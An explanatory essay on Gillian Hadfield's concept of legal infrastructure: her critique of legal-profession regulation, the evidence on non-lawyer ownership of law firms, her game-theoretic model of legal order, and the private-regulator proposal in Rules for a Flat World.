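# Gillian Hadfield on legal infrastructure: Rules for a Flat World and its path into AI governance

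## What did Hadfield mean by legal infrastructure?

Gillian Hadfield is a law professor and economist who studies how societies make their rules. In her book *Rules for a Flat World* (2017), she argues that modern law has grown too slow, costly and complicated for the economy it governs, and that governments should let private suppliers compete to provide more of it. Her argument depends on the concept of *legal infrastructure*, which means the rules, institutions, expertise, documents and practices that people and organisations can use to govern their relationships. Hadfield developed the concept in articles on business law and later used it in her proposals for governing artificial intelligence.

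Hadfield earned a law degree from Stanford University in 1988 and a doctorate in economics there in 1990. Her thesis dealt with long-term contracts and their limits, and the economists Kenneth Arrow and Paul Milgrom sat on the committee. She clerked for Patricia Wald, then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, and taught at Berkeley and Toronto during the 1990s. She was professor of law at the University of Southern California from 2001 to 2018, and also professor of economics there from 2005. *Bio*, the biography on her website, lists her current post as professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University.

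### Who may sell legal services

In the early 2000s Hadfield published several papers in which she imagined that private companies might compete to supply contract law and the rules of corporate governance. No such industry existed, and economists in her audiences regularly asked why nobody was doing it if the idea was so good. Hadfield (2008), in *Legal Barriers to Innovation*, answered that the American legal profession's own rules stood in the way.

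Those rules start from "the practice of law", a category most states define so vaguely that judges have to decide what it covers. The usual definition, services that call for legal knowledge, skill or judgment, comes close to "whatever lawyers do". With few exceptions, only lawyers may sell such services. In 2008 every state except California required future lawyers to complete a three-year degree at a law school accredited by the American Bar Association (ABA), the profession's national body, before they sat the bar exam. States license lawyers separately, so a lawyer licensed only in New York may not draft contracts or negotiate settlements for clients in California, though the ABA has urged states to loosen this restriction a little.

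Other rules require lawyers to own and manage any business that sells legal services, and bar them from sharing their fees with non-lawyers. A company can employ lawyers to advise itself, but it generally cannot sell their advice to anyone else, a restriction known as the ban on the corporate practice of law. The ABA wrote this ban into Model Rule 5.4, a template for the states, in 1983. Most American jurisdictions follow it, according to APRL (2024), an association of lawyers who specialise in professional ethics. The template is binding only where a state adopts it, and judges usually make that decision, so lawyers and former lawyers set the terms on which anyone else may compete with them. In Massachusetts, for example, the fee-sharing ban is a rule of court, set out in the Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.4* (2015).

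The ban still holds in most places. Akers reported in *Tennessee Supreme Court denies private equity ownership of law firms* that on 2 October 2026 Tennessee's highest court kept the state's version but left room to revisit the question. The rejected change would have let private equity companies own law firms (Rabb, 2026, *TN High Court Says 'No' to PE Ownership of Law Firms*). The District of Columbia is an exception, and the D.C. Bar (2026) has proposed that firms there with non-lawyer owners register with it and update their registration each year.

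In 2008, Hadfield was troubled less by the price of lawyers than by the lack of new inventions in legal services. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, had built an online tool that let its engineers produce their own non-disclosure agreements by answering a series of questions. If an answer looked unusual, the tool sent the document to a lawyer. Cisco could use the tool in-house but could not sell the same service, including the lawyer's work, to others, so it had little reason to improve the tool beyond its own needs. An outsider with a similar idea could not raise money from venture capitalists or the stock market, because only lawyers may own a firm that provides this kind of service.

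### More than statutes and cases

By 2010 Hadfield had come to see these restrictions as one part of something larger. She circulated a draft that year called *Law for a Flat World*, a title that *Rules for a Flat World* later echoed. The published version, *Legal Infrastructure and the New Economy* (2012), defined legal infrastructure as the "legal resources available to individuals, organizations, and regulators to help govern relationships". These resources include statutes and court decisions, as well as the contract templates in a law firm's files, court procedure as judges actually run it, the training lawyers get, and the conventional wisdom about which arguments a regulator will accept.

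Hadfield chose the word infrastructure deliberately. A road costs a lot to build and little to use, and people who had no part in building it can drive on it. A contract clause can work the same way. A lawyer drafts it for one deal, it ends up in a database, and other lawyers who never met either party reuse it in their own deals. Legislatures write statutes, but most legal infrastructure, unlike a road, has no designer. It accumulates as a by-product of legal work done for other reasons. German lawyers tend to write shorter contracts than American lawyers do for similar deals, and Hadfield attributes this to the different documents, experience and habits each group inherits.

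Hadfield's wider definition changes what counts as a failure of law. Of two countries with the same contract statute, one may be much worse off because good advice is scarce there or its standard forms suit an economy that no longer exists. A definition limited to statutes and cases would miss this difference and treat the two countries as having the same contract law.

It also makes failure hard to prove, because people don't notice a road that was never built the way they notice a bridge that collapses. Hadfield points out that no one predicted the hub-and-spoke networks that emerged soon after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, so no one could have shown beforehand that they were missing. Her own case rests mainly on theory, and she accepts that there is probably no formal test of whether legal infrastructure is inadequate, or of the opposite claim that it is doing as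 well as anyone could expect.

### Democratic law and economic law

In her 2008 article, Hadfield separated two functions of law that she thought lawyers had conflated. Law's democratic function is to protect rights and democratic institutions and to keep power in balance. Its economic function is to support trade and investment by establishing property rights and making contracts and companies workable. She would judge law in its economic role by how well it promotes economic activity. She thinks markets should play a much larger part in supplying this kind of law, but she does not want them to supply all law.

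She gives two reasons. First, companies that buy legal services can look after themselves. They already buy accounting and engineering without special protection, many employ lawyers to choose legal services for them, and they mostly risk losing profit. Second, when business relationships are varied and keep changing, competing suppliers learn from their customers what works, while legislators and judges get little such feedback. Hadfield adds that markets are "far from perfect" and need a structure that makes them serve public goals as well.

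The line between the functions is less clean than this suggests. In 2008 the economic side consisted of property, contracts and business organisation, but the 2012 paper adds employment law and environmental regulation. Hadfield includes limits on emissions because they correct a market failure, but they also determine how much dirty air some people must breathe so that others can make money, and voters reasonably expect a say in that. Kalis, the chairman of the law firm K&L Gates, accused her in a scathing reply, *The Hadfield Tunnel*, of wanting a few dominant technology companies to pick the rules for their own industry. That is unfair, because in her paper she wants markets to serve public goals. But she left mixed cases like emissions limits largely unsorted there, and offered a way to handle them only later, with her scheme for licensed private regulators.

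### What company lawyers told her

Hadfield's interest in the subject grew partly out of conversations in 2006 and 2007 with general counsel, the chief in-house lawyers of companies. She asked them how the legal system helped innovation and how it got in the way. Her paper reports what she heard from lawyers at Google, Juniper Networks, Mozilla, Cisco and CBS Television. They complained about fees, but mostly said they could not find the kind of help they needed, even though their companies had legal budgets in the millions.

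Kent Walker of Google told Hadfield that no dispute in ten years had depended on the precise wording of a non-disclosure agreement, the contract in which firms promise to keep each other's secrets. "Yet we still spend lots of time dickering about these things," he said. When he sent the other side two pages, he got ten or more back. He attributed this to incentives. Lawyers are blamed when a missing clause causes trouble, but get no credit when restraint in drafting saves a deal. His story does not quite prove that the wording was wasted, since careful wording may be one reason disputes never arose.

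Mark Chandler of Cisco had sued a Chinese competitor over patents. His outside lawyers wanted to file early motions that they expected to lose, because the motions would educate the judge. Chandler expected the press to announce within the hour that Cisco had lost the first round, and investors to read it. He wanted litigators who could see that for themselves. Juniper, which operated across the world from its first day, complained about having a patchwork of advisers, and Mozilla complained about lawyers who did not understand the business. CBS kept meeting lawyers who warned against risks that it had no choice but to take.

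Hadfield called all this "hardly a scientific sample", and she relied more on surveys. A 2006 survey by the BTI Consulting Group covered 250 corporate counsel at large companies. Sixty-eight per cent would not recommend their main law firm, and 61 per cent had replaced a main firm within the previous eighteen months. When asked how a firm could win their business, only 2 per cent named lower rates, while far more wanted lawyers who understood the company.

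These figures establish that clients were unhappy, but not that regulation was the cause. The 61 per cent could even support the opposite view, since clients who switch so often plainly have alternatives. Kalis stressed this point, writing that his firm competed every day against hundreds of other firms, against accountants and consultants, and against its own clients' legal departments. Hadfield replied in *Response to Comments* that a protected market can be closed even when the suppliers in it compete fiercely. Economists care about who may enter the market, with what kind of organisation and whose money. Her argument is the stronger one, because clients who left one partnership of lawyers usually ended up with another.

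### Why supply does not follow demand

Hadfield begins her explanation of the complaints with the companies. The typical large firm of the twentieth century, such as General Motors, did most of its work in-house, largely in one country, and in the same way for years. Managers could coordinate the work by giving instructions. The newer kind of firm, for which she takes Google as the model, works through partners and contractors. Each time a task moves outside the firm, a contract has to replace the manager's instructions. This contract is harder to write than an employment contract because it must cover shared information and changing goals.

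Many of these relationships also cross borders. When Google bought YouTube, it acquired a service that appeared in more than a hundred countries, each with its own laws on privacy, defamation and copyright. It looked for an adviser who had handled such a problem before, found none, and worked out most of the answer itself. Information is also awkward to trade. Arrow, her old teacher, had described the paradox that a buyer cannot value a secret before hearing it and has no need to pay for it afterward. Because products and partners change quickly, legal solutions also go out of date sooner. A company like this needs more legal help than General Motors did but can afford to spend less on each piece of it.

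The supply has changed much less. Lawyers still work case by case and write new contracts by marking up old ones, so contracts get longer. A lawyer at Mozilla told Hadfield of hearing about a seventy-page contract for a $5,000 deal. Legislation has become longer too. The 1887 law that began federal regulation of the railways had 5,800 words, while the health-care bill first put before the Senate in 2009 had 107,000.

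In most industries, a gap like this would attract newcomers. To explain why law is different, Hadfield borrows from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who distinguished ordinary rules from "secondary" rules, the rules for making rules. She argues that legal infrastructure has a similar secondary layer, which determines who may produce law and legal services, and how. Governments and courts have a near-monopoly on making the rules. The legal profession controls legal services, and the ban on the corporate practice of law, which emerged in New York in 1909, keeps out investors and partners from other trades.

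Hadfield's test case is arbitration, which seems to offer a way around the courts but in general has come to resemble a lawsuit. Since 1925 federal law has required American courts to enforce agreements to settle disputes privately, and traders in diamonds, grain and cotton run their own systems. But most commercial arbitrators are lawyers or retired judges, and many state bars treat representing someone in an arbitration as the practice of law. Virginia's bar held that an accountant who did so was practising without a licence. A firm that wanted to try something new would have to begin small, inside a process that lawyers already run. Hadfield therefore proposes letting private bodies compete to write some of the rules, and opening the market for legal services to other owners and other professions.

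### Noll's doubt

The most useful criticism came from Noll, an economist and emeritus professor at Stanford who agreed with most of this. In *Impediments to Innovation in Legal Infrastructure*, published alongside the paper, Noll quibbled with the word "monopoly", because public law comes from many independent bodies and some of them compete. But Noll found Hadfield's account of the costs of self-regulation "well reasoned and compelling", and thought that teams of lawyers, engineers and financial experts should get their chance.

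Noll doubted the last step, from an open market to better law. Besides demand, an invention requires that the inventor can profit from it, that the necessary knowledge exists, and that some organisation can deliver it. Noll saw little trouble with profit, since the best professionals earn well without patents. He was less sure about knowledge, and on organisation he thought Silicon Valley executives' complaints about their lawyers might have a different source. Suppose two firms hold secrets that would be valuable in combination. Each must reveal something to persuade the other to collaborate, and each can then leave and use what it has learned. No contract can cover every such betrayal, because nobody knows in advance what joint research will discover. Economists usually conclude that the firms should merge or form a joint venture. If this problem lay behind the complaints, executives might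 still be blaming their lawyers a decade after reform, when the real trouble was "an impossible contracting problem".

Noll's point applies even to Walker's non-disclosure agreements, which are meant to deal with this danger. A ten-page agreement may protect a secret no better than a two-page one, but that doesn't mean a cleverer supplier could write a two-page agreement that does protect it.

In her reply, Hadfield conceded that lower barriers might be necessary but not sufficient, and that some problems might have no affordable solution. Noll was asking whether a given client could buy a given innovation, but Hadfield was asking what the work leaves behind for everyone else. She held to this point, which justifies the idea of infrastructure. Suppose graphic designers and lawyers set up a company together and draw supply contracts as diagrams. Their first client may get something well short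 of ideal, but the diagrams go into the databases, a law school teaches from them, and a lawyer who changes jobs takes them along and improves them. Improvements could spread in this way because much of what her general counsel disliked, such as slow contracting and timid advice, was common to many companies.

This makes it plausible that an open market would produce better law over time, but it doesn't show how much better or how soon. Hadfield acknowledged this uncertainty in 2008, when she wrote that she could not say whether PrivateContracting, Inc., her imaginary supplier of private contract law, would ever get started.

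## Why did she think law costs so much, and would competition make it cheaper?

In *The Price of Law*, Hadfield (2000) asked why lawyers cost so much, eight years before she blamed the profession's rules for a lack of invention. She went through the usual answers. The answer in popular culture is that lawyers are greedy. Economists point to the expense of legal training, and the profession points to a monopoly that the state grants to protect the public. She found some truth in each answer but none of them compelling. For example, if training is expensive because law is complicated, that still leaves the question of why law is so complicated.

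### Six ways the market fails

Hadfield's explanation begins with the law's complexity. Judges and lawyers constantly distinguish one case from another and add exceptions. Each exception may be sensible, but the people who make it don't pay for the hours that others later spend mastering it. Lawyers who handle complexity well also earn more because of it, so nobody inside the system has much reason to stop adding to it.

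Complexity also makes legal advice a credence good, meaning buyers can't judge, even afterwards, how much of it they needed or how good it was. Clients who lose can't tell whether the lawyer was bad or the case was hopeless, and even those who win don't know whether half the work would have been enough. The lawyer who decides how much work is needed also sells that work, as a mechanic does with repairs.

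In a lawsuit, a lawyer only has to be better than the one on the other side. A slight difference in skill can decide who wins everything, so clients will pay far more for a lawyer who is only a little better. If both sides do this, their chances stay about the same and both bills go up. Changing lawyers halfway is also expensive, because a replacement would charge for the time needed to learn the documents, the witnesses and the client's business. The first lawyer can raise the bill by almost that much before the client has reason to leave.

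Hadfield illustrates the fifth failure, which concerns money already spent, with the auction of a $20 bill. The highest bidder gets the bill, but the runner-up must also pay her own bid. Suppose the bids stand at $18 and $18.50. The lower bidder loses $18 by stopping, while a bid of $19 might win the $20 and leave her $1 ahead. Her rival then faces the same choice, and the bidding can pass $20 without either of them making an obvious mistake. Someone who has bid $19.50 against $20 loses $19.50 by stopping but only 50 cents by winning at $20.50. In general, because money already spent is gone either way, spending another *x* dollars on a case worth *V* is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of winning by more than *x*/*V*, however much the litigant has spent before.

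American litigation resembles this auction because each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose. Together, the two sides can spend more than the case is worth well before either does so alone. When the bids are $18 and $18.50, for example, the bidders have committed $36.50 to a $20 prize. Hadfield mentions the lawsuit described in the bestseller *A Civil Action*, in which eight families accused a manufacturer of dumping hazardous chemicals into the water supply. The families settled for about $8 million. Their costs were $4.8 million and the defence spent more than $7 million, so the two sides together spent about 50% more than the settlement.

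The auction explains why people keep going better than it explains why they start. Bidders who foresaw this would not bid, and litigants who foresee it can settle early, although a defendant did not choose to enter the lawsuit.

The sixth failure is monopoly, which has three sources. Licensing creates an artificial barrier to becoming a lawyer. The natural barrier is that only a limited number of people can do very complicated legal work well, however many licences a state issues. The state has a monopoly on compulsory dispute resolution, so someone who finds the courts too expensive cannot force an unwilling opponent to go elsewhere. Easier entry to the profession would remove only the artificial barrier, so in 2000 Hadfield doubted that barriers to entry were the root of high fees.

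In a market like this, the price depends heavily on what the client can pay, and lawyers' time goes to the clients with the most money, who are mainly companies. Hadfield's evidence came from surveys of Chicago lawyers by the sociologist John Heinz and colleagues. Between 1975 and 1995, the share of lawyers' effort that went to corporate clients rose from 53 to 61 per cent, and the share for personal clients fell from 40 to 29 per cent. The figures fit her account but don't prove it. Chicago's bar roughly doubled in those twenty years, so the total work for personal clients probably grew. Companies' share may also have risen because they needed more legal work, rather than because they outbid other clients.

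### From price to invention, and back to cost

By 2008 Hadfield had come to worry that the profession's control kept legal services from changing. She still denied that a shortage of lawyers made law expensive, since law schools had expanded and the profession had grown a great deal.

Part of the problem, Hadfield argued, is that the rules fix in advance what a legal service is. She retells a story from Richard Susskind, who writes about law and technology. A power tool manufacturer shows its new executives a picture of a drill and asks whether this is what the company sells. When they say yes, the trainers show them a picture of a hole in a wall and tell them that the company sells holes. In Hadfield's view, lawyers keep improving the services they already offer instead of looking for other ways to give clients what they need. Nearly everyone who might find those other ways has had the same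 schooling and taken much the same exam, as if Google's founders had needed a degree in library science before they could work on search.

State-by-state licensing also keeps legal businesses small, which matters most for business ideas that depend on data. Much legal advice consists of predictions, such as how likely a court is to uphold a clause or how much a defective product will cost its maker. Courts, companies and law firms hold records that could improve these predictions. A business that analysed them would need a large market to recover its costs, but it could sell the advice only through locally licensed lawyers.

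This doesn't contradict her 2000 account. Even if lawsuits cost as much as ever in an open market, someone might invent a cheaper way to avoid them.

In *The Cost of Law*, Hadfield (2012) extended her argument from companies to ordinary people and called on the profession to abandon the ban on the corporate practice of law. She still saw the market failures she had described in 2000, but now thought they mattered mostly in big lawsuits and deals. Plenty of lawyers competed for wills, simple bankruptcies and uncontested divorces, but their rates rarely fell below $150 to $200 an hour, at a time when the median household earned just under $50,000 a year. She argued that competition had already pushed prices down towards the cost of providing these services, and that this cost was too high.

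Hadfield uses "cost" to mean everything that stands between a person and useful help. One of her examples is an applicant for a teaching job who has a misdemeanour conviction from 27 years earlier. He ticked "no" when the form asked about a criminal record, believing that the court had erased the conviction, and the job begins in five days. He must first realise that he has a legal problem, then find a lawyer, with no way to judge how good she is, and take time off work to see her. The lawyer may never have handled such a case, and might charge $1,000 to look into his record. She also has to pay for her office, her secretary, her advertising and her own research, and must spread these costs over a small number of clients, while a large company could spread them over thousands.

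Hadfield argued that lawyers could not fill the gap by working for free. She calculated that if every American lawyer gave another hundred hours a year, each person in the country would get about thirty minutes. A task force had found that more than 95 per cent of people in New York's housing, family and consumer debt cases had no lawyer.

She disclosed that she had advised three of the companies the paper discusses, LegalZoom, Pearl.com and AttorneyFee.com, and wrote that her opinions were her own. The disclosure is relevant because the ban stopped LegalZoom, which sold legal documents online, from adding legal advice. Her estimates of lawyers' flat fees also came from AttorneyFee.com, and she warned that their reliability was unclear. The estimates don't show much of a saving, since she put the starting price of a private lawyer's uncontested divorce at about $300 and LegalZoom charged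 $299. She thought lawyers' fees climbed quickly from there, which is plausible, but she had no systematic data on what clients ended up paying.

### Clients who cannot judge

Her explanation of why law costs so much is hard to reconcile with her case for competition. If clients can't tell good legal work from bad, more competition may just reward whoever advertises best. And if lawyers already favor the most profitable work, new investors presumably will too.

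Hadfield's answer to the first worry is scale. Few people have ever hired a particular lawyer in a small town, but many might have used a national company, and they could tell each other about it. A company of that size would also have the money to find out what confuses its customers. She cites research on food advertising, in which firms trying to sell more cereal communicated the link between fibre and health more effectively than doctors' organisations or government agencies did. She also answers the second worry with scale. If a company can handle each problem cheaply enough, it can make money from people who could never afford a lawyer by the hour.

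Online reviews don't help much with credence goods, though. A customer can report that a company was prompt and polite, but not whether the will it wrote is going to hold up thirty years later. Scale probably helps more, because a large company can look for mistakes in thousands of its own files, and its reputation could suffer if others find them first. Whether it corrects the mistakes or hides them depends on who else is checking.

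In *Gillian Hadfield on Right-Regulating Legal Markets*, Hadfield called the slogan "deregulate" misleading, though she had often used it herself, because the legal profession is both over-regulated and under-regulated. Her alternative, "right-regulation", would remove the ban on corporate practice and let many more kinds of people and businesses sell legal help. It would also subject them to the law that governs other sellers, including consumer protection, antitrust law and liability for negligence. She wrote that bar associations discipline lawyers weakly and that legal negligence is harder to prove than negligence in other professions. She also wanted people with data and policy training to design the rules, which lawyers and judges now write without either.

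This answer is better than the one about brands, but incomplete. A client can sue for negligence only after noticing that something went wrong, which is hard with a credence good. Right-regulation therefore needs a regulator that inspects the work itself, for instance by having experts read a sample of files, rather than waiting for complaints.

### The bar's case

The profession's main objection is that a lawyer who works for investors will serve them rather than the client. In 1910 New York's highest court warned that such a lawyer would have no guide "except the sordid purpose to earn money for stockholders". California's supreme court still relied on that reasoning in 2006. The ABA cites core values, including independent judgment, confidentiality and undivided loyalty to the client.

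Hadfield gives the example of insurance companies that pay for their customers' defence and want the lawyers to follow cost-saving guidelines, such as getting approval before filing certain motions and not billing for routine research. Bar authorities have restricted agreements to follow such guidelines, which Hadfield considers a sensible way to control costs. But the insurer keeps the savings, while the customer, who is the lawyer's client, may get a weaker defence, which is what the bar fears.

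In 2008 she replied that the core values amount to compulsory terms in a contract. Confidentiality, for example, makes it harder for lawyers to work with accountants or consultants, and some clients would happily accept less of it for a lower bill. That bargain suits Cisco, which has its own lawyers to weigh it, much better than someone facing eviction, who may not understand what they are giving up.

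So in 2012 she argued instead that if companies could not provide legal services, most Americans with a legal problem would have no help at all, rather than an independent lawyer. She added that the profession had never measured the risks of corporate ownership or compared them with the risks of hiring a lawyer who practises alone. It also hadn't tried the milder remedy of regulating the companies and holding the lawyers they employ to the usual duties. Her argument is convincing for people who now go without help, but less so for those who pay a small firm today and might switch to something cheaper and worse.

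The bar offered little evidence for its opposition to non-lawyer ownership. In 2012 an ABA commission dropped a proposal to let non-lawyer employees own a minority share of their firm, four months after circulating it, and published no analysis of its reasons. A task force of the New York State Bar Association rejected non-lawyer ownership by 16 votes to 1. It had surveyed the state's lawyers, found 78 per cent of them against the ABA's proposal, and concluded that there was "no compelling need" for change. Hadfield objected that the public's need was what mattered.

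### What happened where the ban went

New South Wales, in Australia, began to let non-lawyers own legal firms in 2001. England and Wales, where the market was already more open than the American one, followed with a 2007 law that allowed alternative business structures, which are licensed legal firms that non-lawyers own in whole or in part. The law also made professional bodies separate their regulatory work from their lobbying, under a new board with a majority of non-lawyers. The main regulator of solicitors issued its first licences for these structures in 2012, and by about 2020 roughly one solicitors' firm in ten held one.

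These firms do seem to innovate more. In *Innovation in Legal Services* (2015), a survey for the English regulators, Stephen Roper and colleagues estimated that alternative business structures were 13 to 15 per cent more likely than other solicitors' firms to introduce new services. The effect is modest but in the direction Hadfield predicted in 2008. A survey can adjust for firms' size and type of work, but it can't easily account for the possibility that inventive firms are more likely to apply for the licence.

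The evidence on prices is less encouraging. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, concluded in its *Legal Services Market Study* (2016) that competition was still not working well for individuals and small businesses, who struggled to compare price and quality. Only 17 per cent of providers published their prices. The authority had no unreformed England for comparison, so its findings can't show that the reform failed to lower prices. But they are roughly what one would expect from Hadfield's argument in 2000 that the deeper problem is that clients don't know what they are buying. They are harder to reconcile with *Legal Markets*, where Hadfield (2020) still named almost exclusive reliance on self-regulation as a central reason why legal markets perform badly. England had moved a long way from self-regulation by then, and its ordinary clients were still poorly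 informed.

Nick Robinson's *When Lawyers Don't Get All the Profits* (2016) is probably the most careful comparison of how non-lawyer ownership affects service to ordinary people. Robinson, a legal scholar, used case studies from Britain, Australia and the United States, and found little evidence that such ownership had greatly improved access to legal help. Investors favoured fields such as personal injury, where firms can standardise the work and the other side's insurer often pays. Case studies can show where investors put their money, but they can't isolate the effect of ownership. Isolating it is especially difficult in England because the government cut legal aid sharply in 2013, just as the new firms were getting started.

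There is better evidence for letting in other kinds of workers than for letting in other owners. Hadfield cites *Contesting Professionalism* (2003), a study of English legal aid by Richard Moorhead, Avrom Sherr and Alan Paterson, which found that specialised services gave clients better help than traditional general-practice lawyers did. This supports her belief in specialisation and undercuts the idea that a law licence guarantees quality. But the study predates the reform and has no bearing on outside investors.

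Utah and Arizona were the first American states to lift the ban. In August 2020 Utah's supreme court opened a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which approved businesses could have non-lawyer owners or use non-lawyers and software to give legal advice. Arizona abolished its version of Rule 5.4 from January 2021 and began to license alternative business structures. David Freeman Engstrom, Lucy Ricca and colleagues at Stanford studied both programmes in *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2022) and found few complaints of harm to consumers. That is evidence against the bar's direst predictions, but weaker evidence about the quality of the work, since a client who can't recognise bad advice has no reason to complain.

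Arizona's programme has since grown, while Utah's has shrunk. In *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025), Engstrom, Ricca and Natalie Knowlton counted 136 licensed firms in Arizona, up from 19 in 2022. Utah had 11, down from 39, after its supreme court tightened the conditions to focus the trial on people who lacked legal help. Investors were evidently much keener to enter legal services when a state let them choose their clients.

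Many of Arizona's newcomers handle personal injury claims and mass lawsuits over harmful products. Lawyers in these fields usually take a share of the winnings and charge nothing up front, so their clients could often find a lawyer before the reform. In February 2025 Arizona also licensed a law firm owned by the accounting firm KPMG. This is close to the combination of law and accounting that Hadfield had in mind in 2008, but the firm serves companies, so it is of little use to a tenant facing eviction.

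We can't tell from counts of firms and complaints whether competition makes law cheaper. A better test would track the price and result of one ordinary service, such as an uncontested divorce, from before 2021 onwards in Arizona and in neighbouring states that kept the ban.

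## What does Rules for a Flat World argue and propose?

Letting investors own law firms changes who helps people use the rules, but legislatures and courts still write them. In *Rules for a Flat World*, Hadfield says she thinks competing private companies could write many of the rules if governments checked the results. She argues this partly on the grounds that law doesn't have to come from a government, citing places and times in which it didn't.

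### Law without police

In 1852 the gold miners of Jackass Gulch, California, drew up six simple rules for staking and holding a claim. Hadfield retells the story in *More Markets, More Justice* (2019), an essay that restates much of the book. Anyone who wanted to pan for gold could understand the rules, and the miners settled disputes quickly. Ancient Athens had legislators and courts, but a court that found for a private claimant generally only declared that the other side owed compensation. Hadfield notes that the claimant then had to collect it. She thinks law's task is to make behaviour predictable "without terrorizing or dominating" people, a line Lippe quotes in his admiring review of the book, *Will Trump make legal infrastructure 'great again'*.

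Hadfield and Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford, defined law in *What Is Law?*, a paper they circulated in 2011 and published in 2012. They say that a community has legal order if an identifiable institution deliberately classifies some actions as wrongful, and people largely avoid those actions as a result. Custom doesn't qualify, because nobody decides what it contains. Economists usually define law as the rules that governments make and enforce, which leaves out the miners. Hadfield and Weingast's definition does not mention police or prisons, and the paper's model is meant to show that law can work without them.

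### The buyers' boycott

In the model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, A and B. Each buyer pays a price *P* in advance for goods that are worth *V* to the buyer and cost the seller *c* to deliver properly. Occasionally the seller can save *c* by skimping on one buyer's delivery, which makes it worthless. No court can punish the seller, so the buyers can only refuse to buy next time.

Let δ be the present value of a dollar that arrives one period later. Cheating once gains the seller *c*. If only the cheated buyer stays away for a period, the seller loses δ(*P* − *c*), and if both stay away the loss is twice that. Hadfield and Weingast study the case in which only a joint boycott deters cheating:

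δ(*P* − *c*) < *c* < 2δ(*P* − *c*)

Solving for *c* gives the range in which this happens:

δ*P*/(1 + δ) < *c* < 2δ*P*/(1 + 2δ)

With a price of $100 and δ at 0.9, the range runs from about $47 to $64. If proper delivery costs $55, the seller saves $55 by cheating. Losing one buyer for a period costs the seller $40.50 in present value and losing both costs $81, so A is safe only if B will boycott on A's behalf.

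B can't easily tell when to do that. A may run a warehouse with almost no spare stock, so that a late delivery is worthless to her, while B would hardly notice the delay. Each buyer judges the seller by private standards that others can't easily work out, so the seller can't tell what to avoid either. The buyers therefore need an institution that publicly classifies deliveries as wrongful or not, which Hadfield and Weingast call a "common logic". It could be a court, a merchants' guild or the elders of a village, and it needs no power to punish anyone.

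Agreeing on what counts as wrong doesn't give anyone a reason to act on it. Suppose A pays $100 for goods worth $150 to her, and an undeterred seller would cheat her one time in five. She would still come out ahead by an average of $20 per period, since 0.8 × $150 − $100 = $20. Boycotting the seller would cost her that $20 without undoing the wrong, which may have been done to B rather than to her.

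In the model, A boycotts to show the others that she still finds the common logic useful. They can't observe this directly, so if she keeps buying, they infer that she has given up on it. Nobody then expects another joint boycott, and the seller can cheat freely. Suppose the common logic covers half of the wrongs that matter to her. Maintaining it then saves her an average of $15 a period, so within two periods she recovers the $20 she gives up by boycotting, provided B is likely enough to do his part.

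Hadfield and Weingast use this model to work out what the common logic needs for both buyers to keep supporting it. Its rules must be general enough for A to predict how it would treat situations that haven't come up yet. They must be stable, because otherwise A gains nothing from joining a boycott today, and public, so that the seller knows what to avoid. One body, such as a supreme court, must have the final say on what the rules mean, because if A and B read them differently, an honest disagreement looks like a refusal to support the boycott. The institution should be neutral, since a biased one would be harder to predict, and it should hear arguments from buyers whose circumstances it could not have foreseen. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller had already named generality, stability and clarity among the marks of law. Hadfield and Weingast give a practical reason for these features, which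 is that people need them to coordinate punishment.

The proof shows only that such an order can sustain itself, not how one begins, and the links to neutrality and open argument are conjectures. The order also protects only the people whose help is needed to enforce it. If A and B can deter the seller between them, the rules may leave a third buyer, C, unprotected. Hadfield and Weingast make this point themselves, with A and B as members of an elite and C as a peasant. In a later paper, which Econlib summarised, they argued that the rule of law is stable only where private people do much of the enforcing, a much stronger claim than the boycott model can support.

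### From medieval fairs to the nation state

Hadfield argues that law doesn't need a state, and she also explains how states came to control it. Her history, as First Things' *Law in Flatland* recounts it, starts in the Middle Ages, when suppliers of rules competed. Lords and abbots who held fairs knew that merchants preferred places that protected their goods and enforced their contracts. Venice sent consuls abroad to settle disputes among Italian traders. In thirteenth-century England, a foreigner on trial faced a jury that was half foreign.

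From the late seventeenth century, nation states claimed sole authority over law within their borders. Hadfield thinks this brought large benefits. Until then, the law a stranger followed depended on his faith, his allegiance and his city, as well as the mood of the local barons. One set of national rules, with trained lawyers and orderly courts, gave mass manufacturing a stable legal basis. But she argues that states could have arisen without monopolising law, and that the monopoly left rule-making to committees, legislatures and judges, who solve problems from the top down.

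She thinks this arrangement suited the industrial economy but works poorly in a global, digital one. The publisher's summary of *Rules for a Flat World* cites a study presented at Davos in 2011, which found that growing complexity was global firms' biggest challenge and that law was its biggest source. Ordinary people struggle as well. Hadfield cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one meets online would take about 250 hours a year. In another study, only 9 per cent of people who read a credit card contract recognised both that it contained an arbitration clause and that the clause kept an overcharging dispute out of court.

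Hadfield wants someone to have a reason to keep legal complexity down, but she does not want less law. Some complexity is necessary, because under rules with none, landlords could either always evict tenants or never evict them. Her model is the smartphone, which does more each year but gets no harder to use, because its makers would lose customers if it did. The comparison works best when the people who choose the rules also have to live under them. It fits medieval merchants, who could take their goods to another fair, better than the peasants who lived beside the fair and had to stay.

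### The bottom of the pyramid

The last three chapters of *Rules for a Flat World* deal with the "bottom of the pyramid" (BoP), the roughly four billion people in poor and developing countries who live largely outside formal law. Many have no birth certificate and can't prove they own their homes, so they can't borrow against those homes. In Haiti, where people earned about $1,750 a year on average, starting a business legally cost about $4,000.

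The economist Hernando de Soto and others had argued that bringing such people under legal rules is essential for development. Hadfield agrees, but she objects to the usual method of pressing poor governments to copy the institutions of rich ones. Cambodia ended up with a civil code based on Japan's, property law from Australia and a commercial court system from Canada. She argues that simple rules that work are expensive to design and run, so the countries that most need them are the least able to pay.

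Hadfield would rather let people build rules from the bottom up. One of her examples is microfinance, in which small groups of borrowers meet face to face and press one another to repay. This is close to the boycott model, since the group punishes defaulters without a court. She hopes technology can extend such groups into networks larger than a village, but this will be difficult because much of the pressure comes from having to face one's neighbours. A borrower whom the group treats unfairly also has no neutral steward to appeal to.

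### Markets for rules

For richer countries, Hadfield proposes that private regulators, licensed by the government, compete for customers. She calls the government's role "superregulation", the regulation of regulators. Elected governments would still decide what regulation should achieve but leave most of the detailed rules to the private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits.

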